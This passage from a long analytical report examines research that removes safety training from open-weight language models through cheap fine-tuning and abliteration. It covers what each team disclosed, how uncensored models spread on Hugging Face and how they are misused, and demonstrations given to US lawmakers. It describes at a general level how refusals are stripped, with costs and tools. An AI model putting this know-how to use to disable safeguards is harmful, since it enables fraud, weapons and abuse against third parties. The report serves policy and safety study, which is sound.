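In the example, H ÷ A is 0.2, so publication is worthwhile if it increases the chance of a protective decision by more than one-fifth of the amount it increases the chance of misuse.

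The ratio is most favourable when researchers demonstrate an attack on a weak model before strong ones arrive. Misusing the weak model does little damage, and the paper informs a decision about the strong ones. This is a good argument for experimenting on Llama 2, particularly given NTIA's concern that evidence may come too late. The argument is weaker if the same method works on later models and misusers would not have learned it elsewhere, because H then includes misuse of those models too. For a model that is already strong and public, H is large and no decision can undo the release.

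Researchers can also apply the inequality to each part of a paper. A refusal rate or a price might influence a regulator, while a misuser would learn relatively little from it. Releasing the altered weights would add hardly anything to the regulator's understanding but would let a misuser skip the work entirely. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level scale of disclosure on similar grounds, separating openness about evidence from openness about capability. However, withholding materials makes it harder for other researchers to repeat the experiment and gives a sceptical legislator less reason to believe the result.

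Nobody can estimate a change of half a percentage point in the chance that a government acts, and multiplying one guess by another improves neither. But researchers who withhold a paper because of its risks rely on the same guesses, since they have judged that the misuse they prevent outweighs the protective decisions they forgo, even if they write down no numbers. A rule of always publishing attacks, or of never publishing them, also rests on a guess about how such cases usually turn out. Bostrom suggests that the best reason for a firm commitment to openness may itself be a hazard, namely that convenient exceptions would weaken fragile norms of truthful reporting. The inequality leaves out this harm from withholding.

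Researchers who are unsure whether to publish have one reason to wait, which is that publication can't be undone. This justifies a short delay if they use the time to warn a developer or find out whether a release decision is close. It is a much weaker reason never to publish, since other people may well find the same result and developers will keep releasing models.

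## What each research team published and withheld

Some researchers who removed models' safety training in 2023 and 2024 published nearly everything another team would need to repeat the experiment, while others withheld the altered model, the training data and most of the method. The table compares six of their papers. "Not stated" means the authors announced no decision about that item.

| | Yang and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Gade and colleagues | Lermen and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues | Volkov |
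|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | Not stated | Not stated for Llama; OpenAI held those of GPT-3.5 | Withheld | Withheld | Held by OpenAI | Not stated |
| Training data | Construction described; release not stated | Partly withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Construction described; release not stated | Proprietary |
| Method | Published in detail | Published in detail | Withheld | General technique named, details withheld | Published step by step | Three techniques described |
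| Code | Not stated | Published | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Evaluations promised |
| Test requests | Not stated | Own set withheld; extra results on a public set | Not stated | Available on request | Drawn partly from a public set | Public set |
| Sample answers | Printed | Redacted | Printed | Printed | Described | Cut short |
| Published cost | One GPU-hour | Under $0.20 | Under $200 | Under $200 | Under $245 | Under $2.50 for the larger model |
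| Reason given | Open discussion should prompt defences | The data would make misuse cheaper; the code adds little | Others could misuse the work | To prevent direct misuse and replication | Not stated | Not stated |

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) set out to explain how refusal works inside a model, but their finding also yields a way to remove refusals. They previewed it in an online post on April 27, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and released the full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in June. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published the paper that year. The team described the method openly, and Volkov obtained their altered weights through private correspondence.

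The teams' choices tended to match their views on open weights. Yang and colleagues, who favour releasing models openly, published their procedure and training settings. They acknowledged a notable risk of misuse, but argued that without open discussion malicious people might exploit the technique in secret. This is a good argument for publishing the finding but a weaker one for publishing the settings, which they included so that others could reproduce the work.

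Lermen and colleagues, by contrast, urged Meta to reconsider releasing its powerful models when they announced their result in 2023. Uploading an altered Llama of their own would have undermined that message, so they were probably cautious partly to be consistent and partly because of how they assessed the risk.

### Direct misuse and misuse by replication

Lermen and colleagues gave the clearest account of why they withheld material. They distinguished direct misuse, in which someone obtains the researchers' altered model, from misuse by replication, in which someone repeats the work and misuses the resulting model. They guarded against direct misuse by keeping the weights private and taking standard precautions against theft, and they made replication harder by withholding the dataset and their exact methods.

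They gave more of their reasoning in their 2023 announcement than in the later paper. They considered direct misuse unlikely, partly because other developers had already shared uncensored versions of Llama 2, so a leak would have added little. They also judged that sharing the basic concept, the cost and the results was enough to make their point convincingly. They admitted that the work might still inspire others to recreate it.

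Even so, the paper names LoRA as the technique, describes the general kind of training data and reports that one GPU was enough. These details were hard to leave out because the paper's claim was about efficiency, and LoRA was the reason the training needed so little hardware. Gade and colleagues, who included the same three researchers, said almost nothing about how they had trained BadLlama. They could say less because they claimed only that removing safety training was cheap and effective.

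Lermen and colleagues also offered to share RefusalBench, their list of harmful requests, with anyone who asked. Such a list is usually much less dangerous than the answers, and sharing it on request at least lets the researchers see who wants it. But the wording of a request can help someone misuse a model. Qi and colleagues withheld their test set because small changes to the requests had made the altered models give more practical answers, including links that may have led to real malicious websites.

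The oddest of these decisions was to print sample answers. Gade and colleagues withheld their data and method but printed BadLlama's scam email and its response to a request about making a biological weapon. In the main text of their paper, Lermen and colleagues printed advice on manipulating a partner and a false news article about smoking. Their earlier announcement also included violent threats and an answer about suicide that could hurt a vulnerable reader who never uses a language model.

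The researchers presumably printed these answers because they are persuasive. A refusal rate is abstract, but anyone can read a threatening letter and see what the safety training had been preventing. Full answers also give readers some idea of how good the model's answers are, though a few examples picked by the researchers are weak evidence.

Volkov made the same point more safely by printing only each model's opening line, which is enough to show that the model complied. Zhan and colleagues described their altered GPT-4's most dangerous answers without printing them, but they printed the short exchange that had overcome the model's remaining refusals. That exchange was probably more useful than any single answer to someone with access to a similar model.

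### What an engineer could reproduce

A competent engineer could almost certainly have repeated the result from what Lermen and colleagues published. LoRA had been public since 2021, and people routinely used it for harmless purposes. Qi and colleagues had followed Meta's official fine-tuning instructions for Llama 2, and on OpenAI's service they could adjust only one setting. Llama 2 and the OpenAI model still lost most of their refusals. The settings Lermen and colleagues withheld may have made their method more efficient, but ordinary settings already worked.

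Making the training data takes more effort. Zhan and colleagues estimated that someone else could repeat their experiment with publicly available tools for under $245. About $180 of that would go on writing the requests, generating answers and filtering out the harmless ones, and about $63 on the fine-tuning. On these figures, a misuser could recreate a withheld dataset of 340 examples for less than $200, plus some time.

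That estimate probably understates the value of the data that Lermen and colleagues withheld. In 2024, Volkov reused their dataset and BadLlama's instead of building a new one. He worked at Palisade Research, as did most of the BadLlama team, so the data stayed within a small group. An outsider would have had to do more work to get data of the same quality. But the results from 10 and 100 examples had shown that an outsider who only wanted a model that didn't refuse could manage with much less data.

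Other teams published what Lermen and colleagues withheld. Yang and colleagues had already released a detailed procedure by the time of the 2023 announcement, which cites their work. They built their dataset with an automated method to show how cheaply an attacker could build one. Withholding details protects very little once another team has published a procedure for the same result, because readers can turn to that paper instead.

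Withholding the material still made sense as a way to stop less capable or less determined people. Many people can run a file someone else prepared but would not build a dataset and debug a training run. A ready-made dataset would have helped some of them, and altered weights nearly all of them. The weights were therefore the most important thing to withhold, although the uncensored models already available reduced the benefit.

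Lermen and colleagues were right that publishing the concept, cost and results would not give readers a finished tool, but it gave a competent engineer enough to build one. They seem to have understood this, since they said they did not want to make replication easy and never claimed to have prevented it.

### What other scientists could check

Whether other scientists could verify the work depends on the claim. The general claim, that cheap fine-tuning removes most refusals, was easy to test because anyone could download Llama 2-Chat and fine-tune it on a small dataset of their own. Several teams got similar results with different data. This is better evidence than one team rerunning another's files, because a mistake in a shared dataset could affect both experiments.

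Lermen and colleagues did not explain why their count of the original model's refusals rose between the announcement and the paper. A researcher who asked for RefusalBench could look into this by running the same 783 requests on the original model, which is public. Nobody outside the team could check the altered model's count of 5 refusals, because that would require its weights or a full set of its answers.

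BadLlama is harder still to check. Only one evaluator scored its helpfulness, and no one else can rate the answers because the team did not publish them. The training method is also uncertain, because Volkov's account of whether the team used a technique like LoRA conflicts with that of Gade and colleagues. A few sentences about the method would have settled this without helping a misuser much, since LoRA was already standard.

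Qi and colleagues found a better compromise by withholding their own test set but repeating the measurements on AdvBench, a public benchmark they considered less practical for misuse. Other researchers could run the published code on the same requests and compare results, which would let them check the main finding at little risk. They couldn't confirm the results on the withheld requests, which are more realistic and matter most for judging harm.

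Qi and colleagues also accepted that their results on GPT-3.5 Turbo might stop being reproducible, because OpenAI could change its safeguards after hearing about the attack. They thought a safer service was worth that risk. Demonstrations on commercial services can therefore become impossible to verify, even when the researchers withhold nothing, whereas an experiment on a downloaded model remains repeatable.

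In July 2024, Volkov promised more openness for his work on Llama 3. He planned to publish open-source, reproducible evaluations on August 12, along with the altered models' full answers to HarmBench. The evaluations would let others see how he had scored the models and run the same test on models they had altered themselves. The full answers would let others judge their quality independently, which the earlier Llama 2 studies do not. Publishing them would also put hundreds of harmful answers online, though most would presumably be of little use to anyone seriously intending harm.

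Researchers can also check each other's work privately. Volkov ran his performance tests on altered weights that Arditi and colleagues had given him, so he measured their result without needing a public release. He still planned to repeat their procedure himself, which would have been a stronger test. But private sharing favours people who already know one another. A sceptic from outside the field, whose agreement would be more persuasive to a legislator, may be unable to get the files.

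Publishing only the concept, cost and results therefore seems to have been enough for the policy argument, which depends on refusals being cheap to remove and not on whether a model refused 5 requests or 15. But it was enough partly because other teams published more. If every team had withheld its data, method and weights, a sceptical reader would have had only matching claims to go on. By being more open, Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues took on more of the risk of publication and made the more cautious papers easier to believe.

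### Arguing from what is already public

A team that publishes later can argue that it adds little to what people already know. Qi and colleagues used a version of this argument to defend releasing their code, saying the release would not significantly change access to the attack because normal fine-tuning already weakened safety. That seems right, given that their code largely automated procedures that Meta and OpenAI encouraged customers to use. They did not apply the argument to all of their data, which implies they thought some of it would make a difference.

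Other researchers cited the same kind of evidence but withheld more. Lermen and colleagues cited the existing uncensored models as a reason to think that a leak would do little harm, but they kept their weights private. Gade and colleagues listed similar models as a sign that developers would keep releasing them, but released nothing themselves. Volkov observed that people soon publish altered versions of the few open models with safety training, but he did not offer this as a reason for his own openness. Existing availability lowers the expected harm of publishing, but a team still has to decide whether the benefits justify the harm that remains.

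As with marginal risk, small contributions can also add up over a series of papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a model's refusals takes a newcomer 100 hours of work, and that each of five papers shortens the job by a fifth:

100 → 80 → 64 → 51 → 41 → 33 hours

Each paper saves at most 20 hours, but together the five cut the work by two-thirds. A fairer test would compare the present with a world without any of the five, although that world is harder to imagine and hobbyists would have found some of the time-saving methods themselves.

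Early on, Yang et al. and Qi et al. published usable procedures for removing safety training through ordinary fine-tuning, so later teams probably added little to the instructions already public.

The paper by Arditi and colleagues is a harder case because its method was new. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity, controls refusal in each. Erasing this pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. Editing the weights can make the erasure permanent, which is the basis of abliteration, a technique that makers of uncensored models soon adopted.

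In early 2024 it was widely known that people could cheaply remove refusals, but not that they could do so with this technique. The phrase "already known" obscures that difference. Earlier publications are a good defence for another fine-tuning demonstration, since it teaches readers roughly what the earlier ones did. They are a weaker defence for a paper that introduces an easier technique, even if the outcome is the same. Such a paper needs to show that the technique itself adds little risk, or that the scientific value justifies the risk.

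This work had scientific value because researchers had known little about how models produce refusals, and understanding this might eventually help developers make refusals harder to remove. Other researchers could also test the explanation because the method was public, whereas nobody outside the BadLlama team could re-examine its work this way. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) qualifies the explanation, identifying four distinct directions that produce different styles of refusal.

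Later demonstrations are less clearly useful to policymakers. A legislator who already accepts that safety training can be removed for $200 learns little from hearing that it now costs less, while every simplified step helps people who want to misuse a model. Later papers therefore need another justification, such as showing that newer models or new defences also fail. Volkov's paper partly meets this standard because Meta had released Llama 3 with new safety work. His comparison of three removal techniques is harder to justify on policy grounds, since one would have been enough to show that the new safety work had failed.

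### Guidelines for releasing attack material

The teams made these decisions with little outside guidance. Henderson and colleagues, the same seven researchers as Qi and colleagues, complained in a January 2024 policy brief for Stanford University that AI safety researchers lacked guidelines for releasing prompts and data from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They had found that some researchers published detailed instructions for cyber attacks and links to real malicious websites. Such details add almost nothing to the evidence that a model is unsafe, so a rule against publishing them would do little harm to research.

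They asked government agencies to consider drafting guidelines and to support safe harbours, which would protect researchers from unnecessary legal liability for responsible work. A researcher who fears a lawsuit may avoid testing a model or hide useful results, but a safe harbour without guidelines could protect careless publication. Making legal protection depend on following published guidelines would give researchers a reason to follow them.

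Academic conferences had general ethics rules, but these left a lot to the authors. Yang and colleagues pledged to uphold the code of ethics of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in the same paper that printed their full training settings. NeurIPS published the work of Arditi and colleagues in its main programme, even though the abstract presents the technique as a new way to disable refusals. These examples suggest that authors could not expect a conference to decide for them which details to leave out, though they don't show that either conference acted wrongly.

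More specific advice appeared in 2026, when the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark made a recommendation and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed a four-level disclosure scale. Both would have helped the 2023 teams consider each item in a paper separately, instead of deciding only whether to publish or suppress the whole paper. But a team that disagrees with this advice can ignore it.

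A useful guideline for this kind of research would ask authors to say whether they published or withheld each item in the table, and why. This would not have been much work for any of these teams, and several had clearly thought about most of the items already. Readers could then tell whether a missing dataset was a safety measure or an oversight. Other researchers would also know whom to ask for access and on what terms, which the offer to share RefusalBench on request does not specify.

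A disclosure guideline could not force teams to agree. A researcher who believes that open discussion produces better defences will still release more than one who wants governments to restrict open weights, and a misuser can use whichever paper reveals more. The least cautious team therefore sets the level of disclosure for everyone, unless teams working on the same attack at the same time compare their plans before publishing, as security researchers sometimes do when several of them find the same flaw.

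## Where uncensored models came from

Withholding a dataset or method offers little protection if the people who make uncensored models never needed it. Most of them share their work openly on Hugging Face, the largest site for downloadable models, so researchers can look for signs of academic influence. They can check whether a paper came out before the models it supposedly inspired, whether the models' makers credit it, and whether the makers use the same method to remove refusals. Timing can rule out a paper's influence but cannot prove it. A shared method also proves little, because people who understand fine-tuning may arrive at it independently. Explicit credit is the best evidence, but its absence means little because hobbyists have no obligation to cite anyone.

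### Uncensored models before the papers

Hobbyists were sharing uncensored models before the first demonstrations that fine-tuning removes safety training came out in October 2023. By then, they had been sharing uncensored versions of the smallest Llama 2 for about three months, and the BadLlama team could use WizardLM-uncensored as a comparison. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found that the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face began to rise in April 2023, from 42 that month to 872 in March 2025.

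The early makers also tended to work differently from the academic teams. They often took a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, deleted the refusals and moral advice, and trained a model on the rest. Makers who did this to a base model had no safety training to undo, while the academic teams started from finished chat models. The difference should matter to legislators, even if it might not matter to a misuser, because only the academic experiments tested whether a developer's safeguards last.

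That difference has since blurred. Lin and colleagues found 637 uncensored models whose makers listed their training data. Of these, 454 used data containing harmful material, which is closer to what Yang and colleagues did, and 183 used data without refusals. Lin and colleagues cite several removal demonstrations as research on training with harmful data, but do not trace any model to them. Some of the harmful data came from Reddit and role-play forums, which suggests that its collectors wanted a model for adult fiction, not to repeat an experiment.

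Makers do rely on more general academic research. At least 358 of the models used LoRA, and another 134 used a variant of it. But LoRA has many harmless uses, so its popularity isn't evidence that the later papers had any influence.

The clearest borrowing in 2023 was by academics from hobbyists. The BadLlama comparison is one example. Zhan and colleagues also used an uncensored derivative to write their training data, and Gopal and colleagues built their influenza experiment on another. Lin and colleagues later collected 227 stock refusal phrases from hobbyists' data-cleaning scripts and used them to count refusals in their own tests.

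New open-weight models seem to have encouraged hobbyists more than new papers did. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025, *Future Internet*) found that jumps in the number of uncensored models appeared to follow major releases, starting with Llama 2 in July 2023. Sokhansanj describes the growth as a move from research studies and exploratory work to systematic practice in the open-source community. For fine-tuning, this overstates the role of research, since the community was already using it to uncensor models when the studies appeared.

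People who made uncensored models later may still have copied Yang and colleagues' procedure. Nobody seems to have documented such a case, however, and a hobbyist who wanted an uncensored model in late 2023 could have learned how to make one from other hobbyists.

### Abliteration and its academic source

Abliteration came from published research. Lin and colleagues attribute it to Arditi and colleagues, whose findings on how models refuse supplied the technique used to make abliterated models.

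Most makers of abliterated models probably didn't need to read the paper, because a few programmers had turned it into scripts. Lin and colleagues found 548 of these models, not counting compressed copies. The makers of 180 named the script they had used, and they named only six different scripts in total. Counting academic citations on model pages would therefore understate the paper's influence.

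In late 2025, a developer named Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free tool that automates the process. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, estimates that makers published about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of makers the company had identified rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Weidmann's tool accounted for 54% of the new models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after the release, other methods still produced about 155 models a month, well above the earlier average, so the tool accounts for most but not all of the increase.

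10a Labs says removing refusals previously required a working knowledge of a model's internals. Judging by the six scripts, it was already easier than that by early 2025. Still, running somebody else's script takes some programming experience, and the new tool requires much less.

Abliteration has not produced more compliant models than fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues gave a sample of models 55 harmful requests and counted the responses that contained no refusal phrase. These made up 78% of responses from fine-tuned models, compared with 21% from the models they were based on, and 68% of responses from abliterated models, compared with 13% from the models they were based on. Each group had only 12 altered models, so the difference between 78% and 68% may be due to chance.

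The main advantage of abliteration is speed. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release (carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). Volkov had counted a delay of 20 days for the larger Llama 3. The models differ and the 90-minute figure is a tool-maker's boast, but the figures suggest that people can now download an uncensored version much sooner after a model's release.

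It is hard to know how much of this would have happened if Arditi and colleagues had not published. Uncensored models would certainly exist, and another research team might have found the same pattern before long. But hobbyists had been removing refusals for about a year, apparently without finding it. For abliteration, unlike fine-tuning, publication therefore quite likely gave makers the technique sooner than they would otherwise have had it.

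### How many there are

Abliteration has spread quickly since. Hugging Face had over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News. The report also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods.

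Other counts cover different periods and define an uncensored model differently.

| Source | Period covered | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | 11,598 models | Altered models, compressed copies and models that never had safety training |
| Sokhansanj | To 9 September 2025 | 8,608 repositories, 43.1 million downloads | Models with certain keywords in their names, tags or descriptions |
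| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 original models, 12,360 repositories in all | The larger total adds compressed copies, combinations of models and harmful datasets |
| WXXI News | 2024 and May 2026 | About 600, then over 6,000 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face |
| The Irish Times | Late 2025 to 2026 | Over 3,500 models, 13 million downloads | Models made with Weidmann's tool, by his own account |

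A repository is a page holding one model or one version of it. The same altered model can appear in several repositories, because other users compress it to run on ordinary computers and upload the compressed copies separately. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every original. Its figure of 3,471 is therefore the best available estimate of how often someone made a new uncensored model, while the larger totals mainly show how widely people copied them. The estimate is uncertain because GPT-5 sorted the search results and nobody at the company measured how accurate the sorting was.

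Lin and colleagues use the broadest definition, counting any model without proper safeguards. Seven of the ten most downloaded models in their study are ordinary releases from Mistral and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, that nobody had stripped of safety training. These seven account for about 40% of all downloads in the study, so its download figures are a poor guide to the popularity of altered models.

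Sokhansanj's keywords include "roleplay", which may have brought in some models that still refuse harmful requests. He tested 20 altered models on 50 requests, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models. The best laboratory results were closer to 100%, but they came from different tests. The article was peer-reviewed. In January 2026, Sokhansanj published a two-page notice about it, which is worth checking before relying on the exact figures.

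Weidmann's total of more than 3,500 is hard to reconcile with the independent survey. 10a Labs' estimates imply that people had made roughly 800 original models with his tool by early March 2026. His total could still be right if it includes compressed copies or if production rose sharply that spring.

10a Labs found that 41% of the repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or home computer. Small models tend to know less, so an increase in the number of uncensored models does not mean an equal increase in dangerous ability.

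### What a download can show

Downloads give some idea of demand. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across thousands of repositories, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model from Alibaba. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) lists in an appendix the monthly downloads, as of September 2024, for two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model: 627,494 for Meta's own and 1,257 for an uncensored one. Other uncensored versions existed, so the real gap was smaller, but most people who downloaded the model evidently did not seek out an uncensored one.

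Download counts can overstate or understate the number of users, though. Someone who runs a model on a new rented computer each day may download it every time. But one download can also serve thousands of people. Lin and colleagues describe a commercial role-play service with over 14,000 active users that ran on two uncensored models under new names, each of which the company needed to download only once.

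Most importantly, download counts don't measure what people ask the model. A novelist, a security researcher and a fraudster each count as one download. Ten times as many downloads could mean ten times as much harm, or almost no additional harm if the new users are hobbyists and the serious misusers already had a suitable model.

### The case for a model that does not refuse

Eric Hartford, who created the Dolphin family of uncensored models, argues for them partly on the basis of ownership. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* quotes him as saying of his own model, "I want an answer, I do not want it arguing with me." He also argues that ChatGPT reflects American culture and law and has a progressive political bias, and that every political and religious group deserves a model suited to it.

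Hartford asked GPT-4 for a counter-argument and published it. The counter-argument was that he had overlooked the inherent risk of misuse, even though he had said people should not use such models to make bombs or drugs. In *GPT-4's Rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford granted that both sides had some validity but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

Weidmann compares a language model to a search engine and thinks criminal use is unavoidable with a general tool. He told NPR that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, which he thinks creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

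These complaints have some basis, because models do refuse harmless requests. Meta found that Llama 2-Chat objected to a recipe with an alarming name. What counts as harmful also varies between countries. Sokhansanj's 50 "unsafe" requests include one for a poem praising Tibetan independence, because he based part of the test on Chinese regulations. Someone in Dublin can ask for that poem without doing anything wrong, and an altered model is not more dangerous because it writes it.

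The argument is much weaker for requests that could hurt other people. Owning a model may entitle someone to choose its politics, but the target of a fraud or a bomb also has an interest in what the model will help with, and has no say in how its owner alters it. Existing techniques tend to remove political refusals and refusals of harmful requests together. Sokhansanj suggests developing models that communities or users can adjust to their own values, which would meet many of Hartford's objections without removing every safeguard. People who object to any limit on their own computer would presumably still want an uncensored version.

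Money is another motive. According to 10a Labs, the company Venice.ai commissioned a model from Hartford and sells access to it alongside mainstream models such as GPT-5.4. Other users then made 73 copies of that model for their own purposes. The uncensored models that companies sell are therefore often the same ones that hobbyists share for free.

### Use and misuse

Sexual fiction seems to be one of the main uses of uncensored models. Lin and colleagues classified the models by what their makers advertised, and a model could fall into several categories. They found 5,056 for general uncensored content, 3,446 for sexual role-play and 2,369 for sexual stories, but only 413 for offensive cybersecurity. They call all ten of their categories malicious, including medical advice, which seems much too broad.

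Some uses of uncensored models are legitimate. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) used four small uncensored models to test whether a model could make its own answers less harmful by criticizing them. A model that refuses everything would have been useless for that experiment. Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

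Published applications are better evidence of how uncensored models are used than the models themselves, because programmers have to say what their software is for. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects built on uncensored models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. The rest could be used for either malicious or legitimate purposes. Lin and colleagues had earlier found 229 such projects and classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. Two security professionals checked all 229 by hand. Misuse may have become more common between the two surveys, but the different methods could also explain much of the gap, so the 25% figure is not a reliable measure of how many people use these models to do harm.

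The number of applications depends more on how easily people can run an uncensored model than on how easily they can remove a model's refusals. 10a Labs found about 30 new projects a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before Weidmann's tool appeared, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Hartford's Dolphin models lead among application developers, with 30% of the projects, largely because Ollama offers them by default rather than because of any new way of removing refusals.

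The best-documented misuse is sexual. The role-play service with over 14,000 active users reportedly hosted prompts associated with child sexual abuse. Lin and colleagues say the service had rules against such material and had begun removing it, but that some users found ways around the rules.

There is also some evidence that criminals use uncensored models for hacking. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models. Most advertised applications, and in the others experienced users taught newcomers to build their own. WormGPT, one of the best-known criminal chatbots, reportedly ran on a 2021 model from EleutherAI that never had safety training. Its makers had no refusals to remove, so neither fine-tuning research nor abliteration could have helped them.

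Evidence about terrorism is more limited. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. The claim is unverified and describes only research. Hadley reports that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. He does not say that any involved an uncensored model, and WXXI News notes that people have also used popular chatbots with their safeguards intact to plan mass violence.

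These records probably understate misuse. A model run on a private computer needs no account and leaves no log with a provider. Hadley also points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. The lack of a confirmed attack involving an uncensored model is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

### What hosting platforms allow

Hugging Face has a content policy, but according to Lin and colleagues, the company does not check for uncensored models before people publish them and acts only when a user reports one. It had labeled 1,916 of the models they found (17%) as unsuitable for some audiences. The label warns people who come across such a model by accident but does not stop people who are looking for one.

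GitHub told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. It allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because it considers such code educational and useful to security researchers. This policy is sensible for ordinary security software, and it also leaves developers largely free to share tools that remove refusals.

Platforms could do more, starting with the accounts that copy models. More than 1,000 accounts make uncensored models, and most have published only one, but 10a Labs found that three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies. Action against a few accounts could therefore affect many uncensored models. It would also affect many other models, since uncensored ones make up only 6% of what one of the three has published.

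The second-largest of these accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs reports that further copies remain available elsewhere. Lin and colleagues had already found a third of the uncensored models in their study on at least one of five other platforms. These included 1,670 on ModelScope, a Chinese site, even though Sokhansanj says the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there. After Lin and colleagues reported their findings, two of the five platforms promised to improve their services.

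Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available to the public if platforms such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models.

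## Demonstrations shown to lawmakers and the press

Few legislators are likely to read a paper on fine-tuning or try an uncensored model at home, but some have heard about such models from campaigners or used one on a researcher's laptop. Newspapers have also run tests for their readers. These demonstrations reach people who would not read the research, but they give them much less to check than a paper does.

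### An argument in the Senate

On 13 September 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer brought technology executives, civil rights leaders and campaigners to the first AI Insight Forum, a six-hour meeting mostly closed to the press. By his count, more than two-thirds of senators attended. The guests included Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI.

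According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Press Herald, Harris told the room that his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Two people familiar with the meeting said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet. The Center for Humane Technology confirms on its podcast page that Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg.

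The cost and time suggest fine-tuning, though the reports do not name the technique. The cost is at least four times what the BadLlama team reported a month later, and may have covered a larger model or some failed attempts. The senators apparently did not see a model at work, but heard one man describe an experiment and another describe what a search would find.

Two senators who were present later remembered the weapon as anthrax and said Zuckerberg had pointed to YouTube. Harris replied that such guides did not come up there and would be less detailed anyway. One senator called the exchange one of the only moments that caught people's attention, because nearly every other speaker had made the same point about protecting innovation with safeguards. The meeting still moved straight on to the next speaker. Senators could not ask questions during the morning session, which may explain some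 of the lack of interest. Elizabeth Warren complained to reporters about this restriction.

As reported, Zuckerberg did not deny that Harris's team had removed the safeguards, but he denied that it mattered. His prepared statement, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023), had listed Meta's protections, including fine-tuning for alignment and filters that cloud companies would add to the versions "most people will actually use". That is a reasonable answer about most people, but Harris was talking about those who would use other versions.

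Later accounts differ on who won. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, a March 2024 article written partly with AI software, retells a Politico story in which Zuckerberg found the same information with a simple Google search and the room burst out laughing. An anonymous official told Politico that it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". The Post's report on the forum mentions neither a search nor laughter. Another article, *Meta made its Llama 2 AI model open-source because 'Zuck has balls'*, states as fact that Llama 2 can give detailed instructions for turning anthrax into a weapon. Harris's claim has therefore circulated both as a debunked scare and as an established fact, although nobody had published the model's answer for an expert to check.

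Other evidence from 2023 supports Zuckerberg's view of Llama 2 itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress that summer that AI tools could fill in some of the steps towards a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably", and his company's models were stronger than Meta's. In July, Meta's Nick Clegg described the problems found in weapons-related tests of Llama 2 as "very marginal", according to Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023), though Meta was not a neutral judge. The invented facts in the influenza exercise by Gopal and colleagues also support Zuckerberg's view. Harris had a stronger case about the safeguards, as the following month's papers showed.

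### House members at the keyboard

On 22 April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre in Omaha, invited House members to a closed session where they could use altered models themselves. Dana Nickel reported in Politico that the session included American and foreign models with their names concealed (*House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, 2026). NCITE also gave reporters results from a comparison in which its researchers asked two models for a plan to attack a national celebration in Washington. A model with safeguards refused, and an abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Nickel does not say whether the second was an altered copy of the first.

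Battafarano, writing for NCITE in *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks*, reports that members of Congress and the centre's students typed many of the requests. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said that models without safeguards had answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb.

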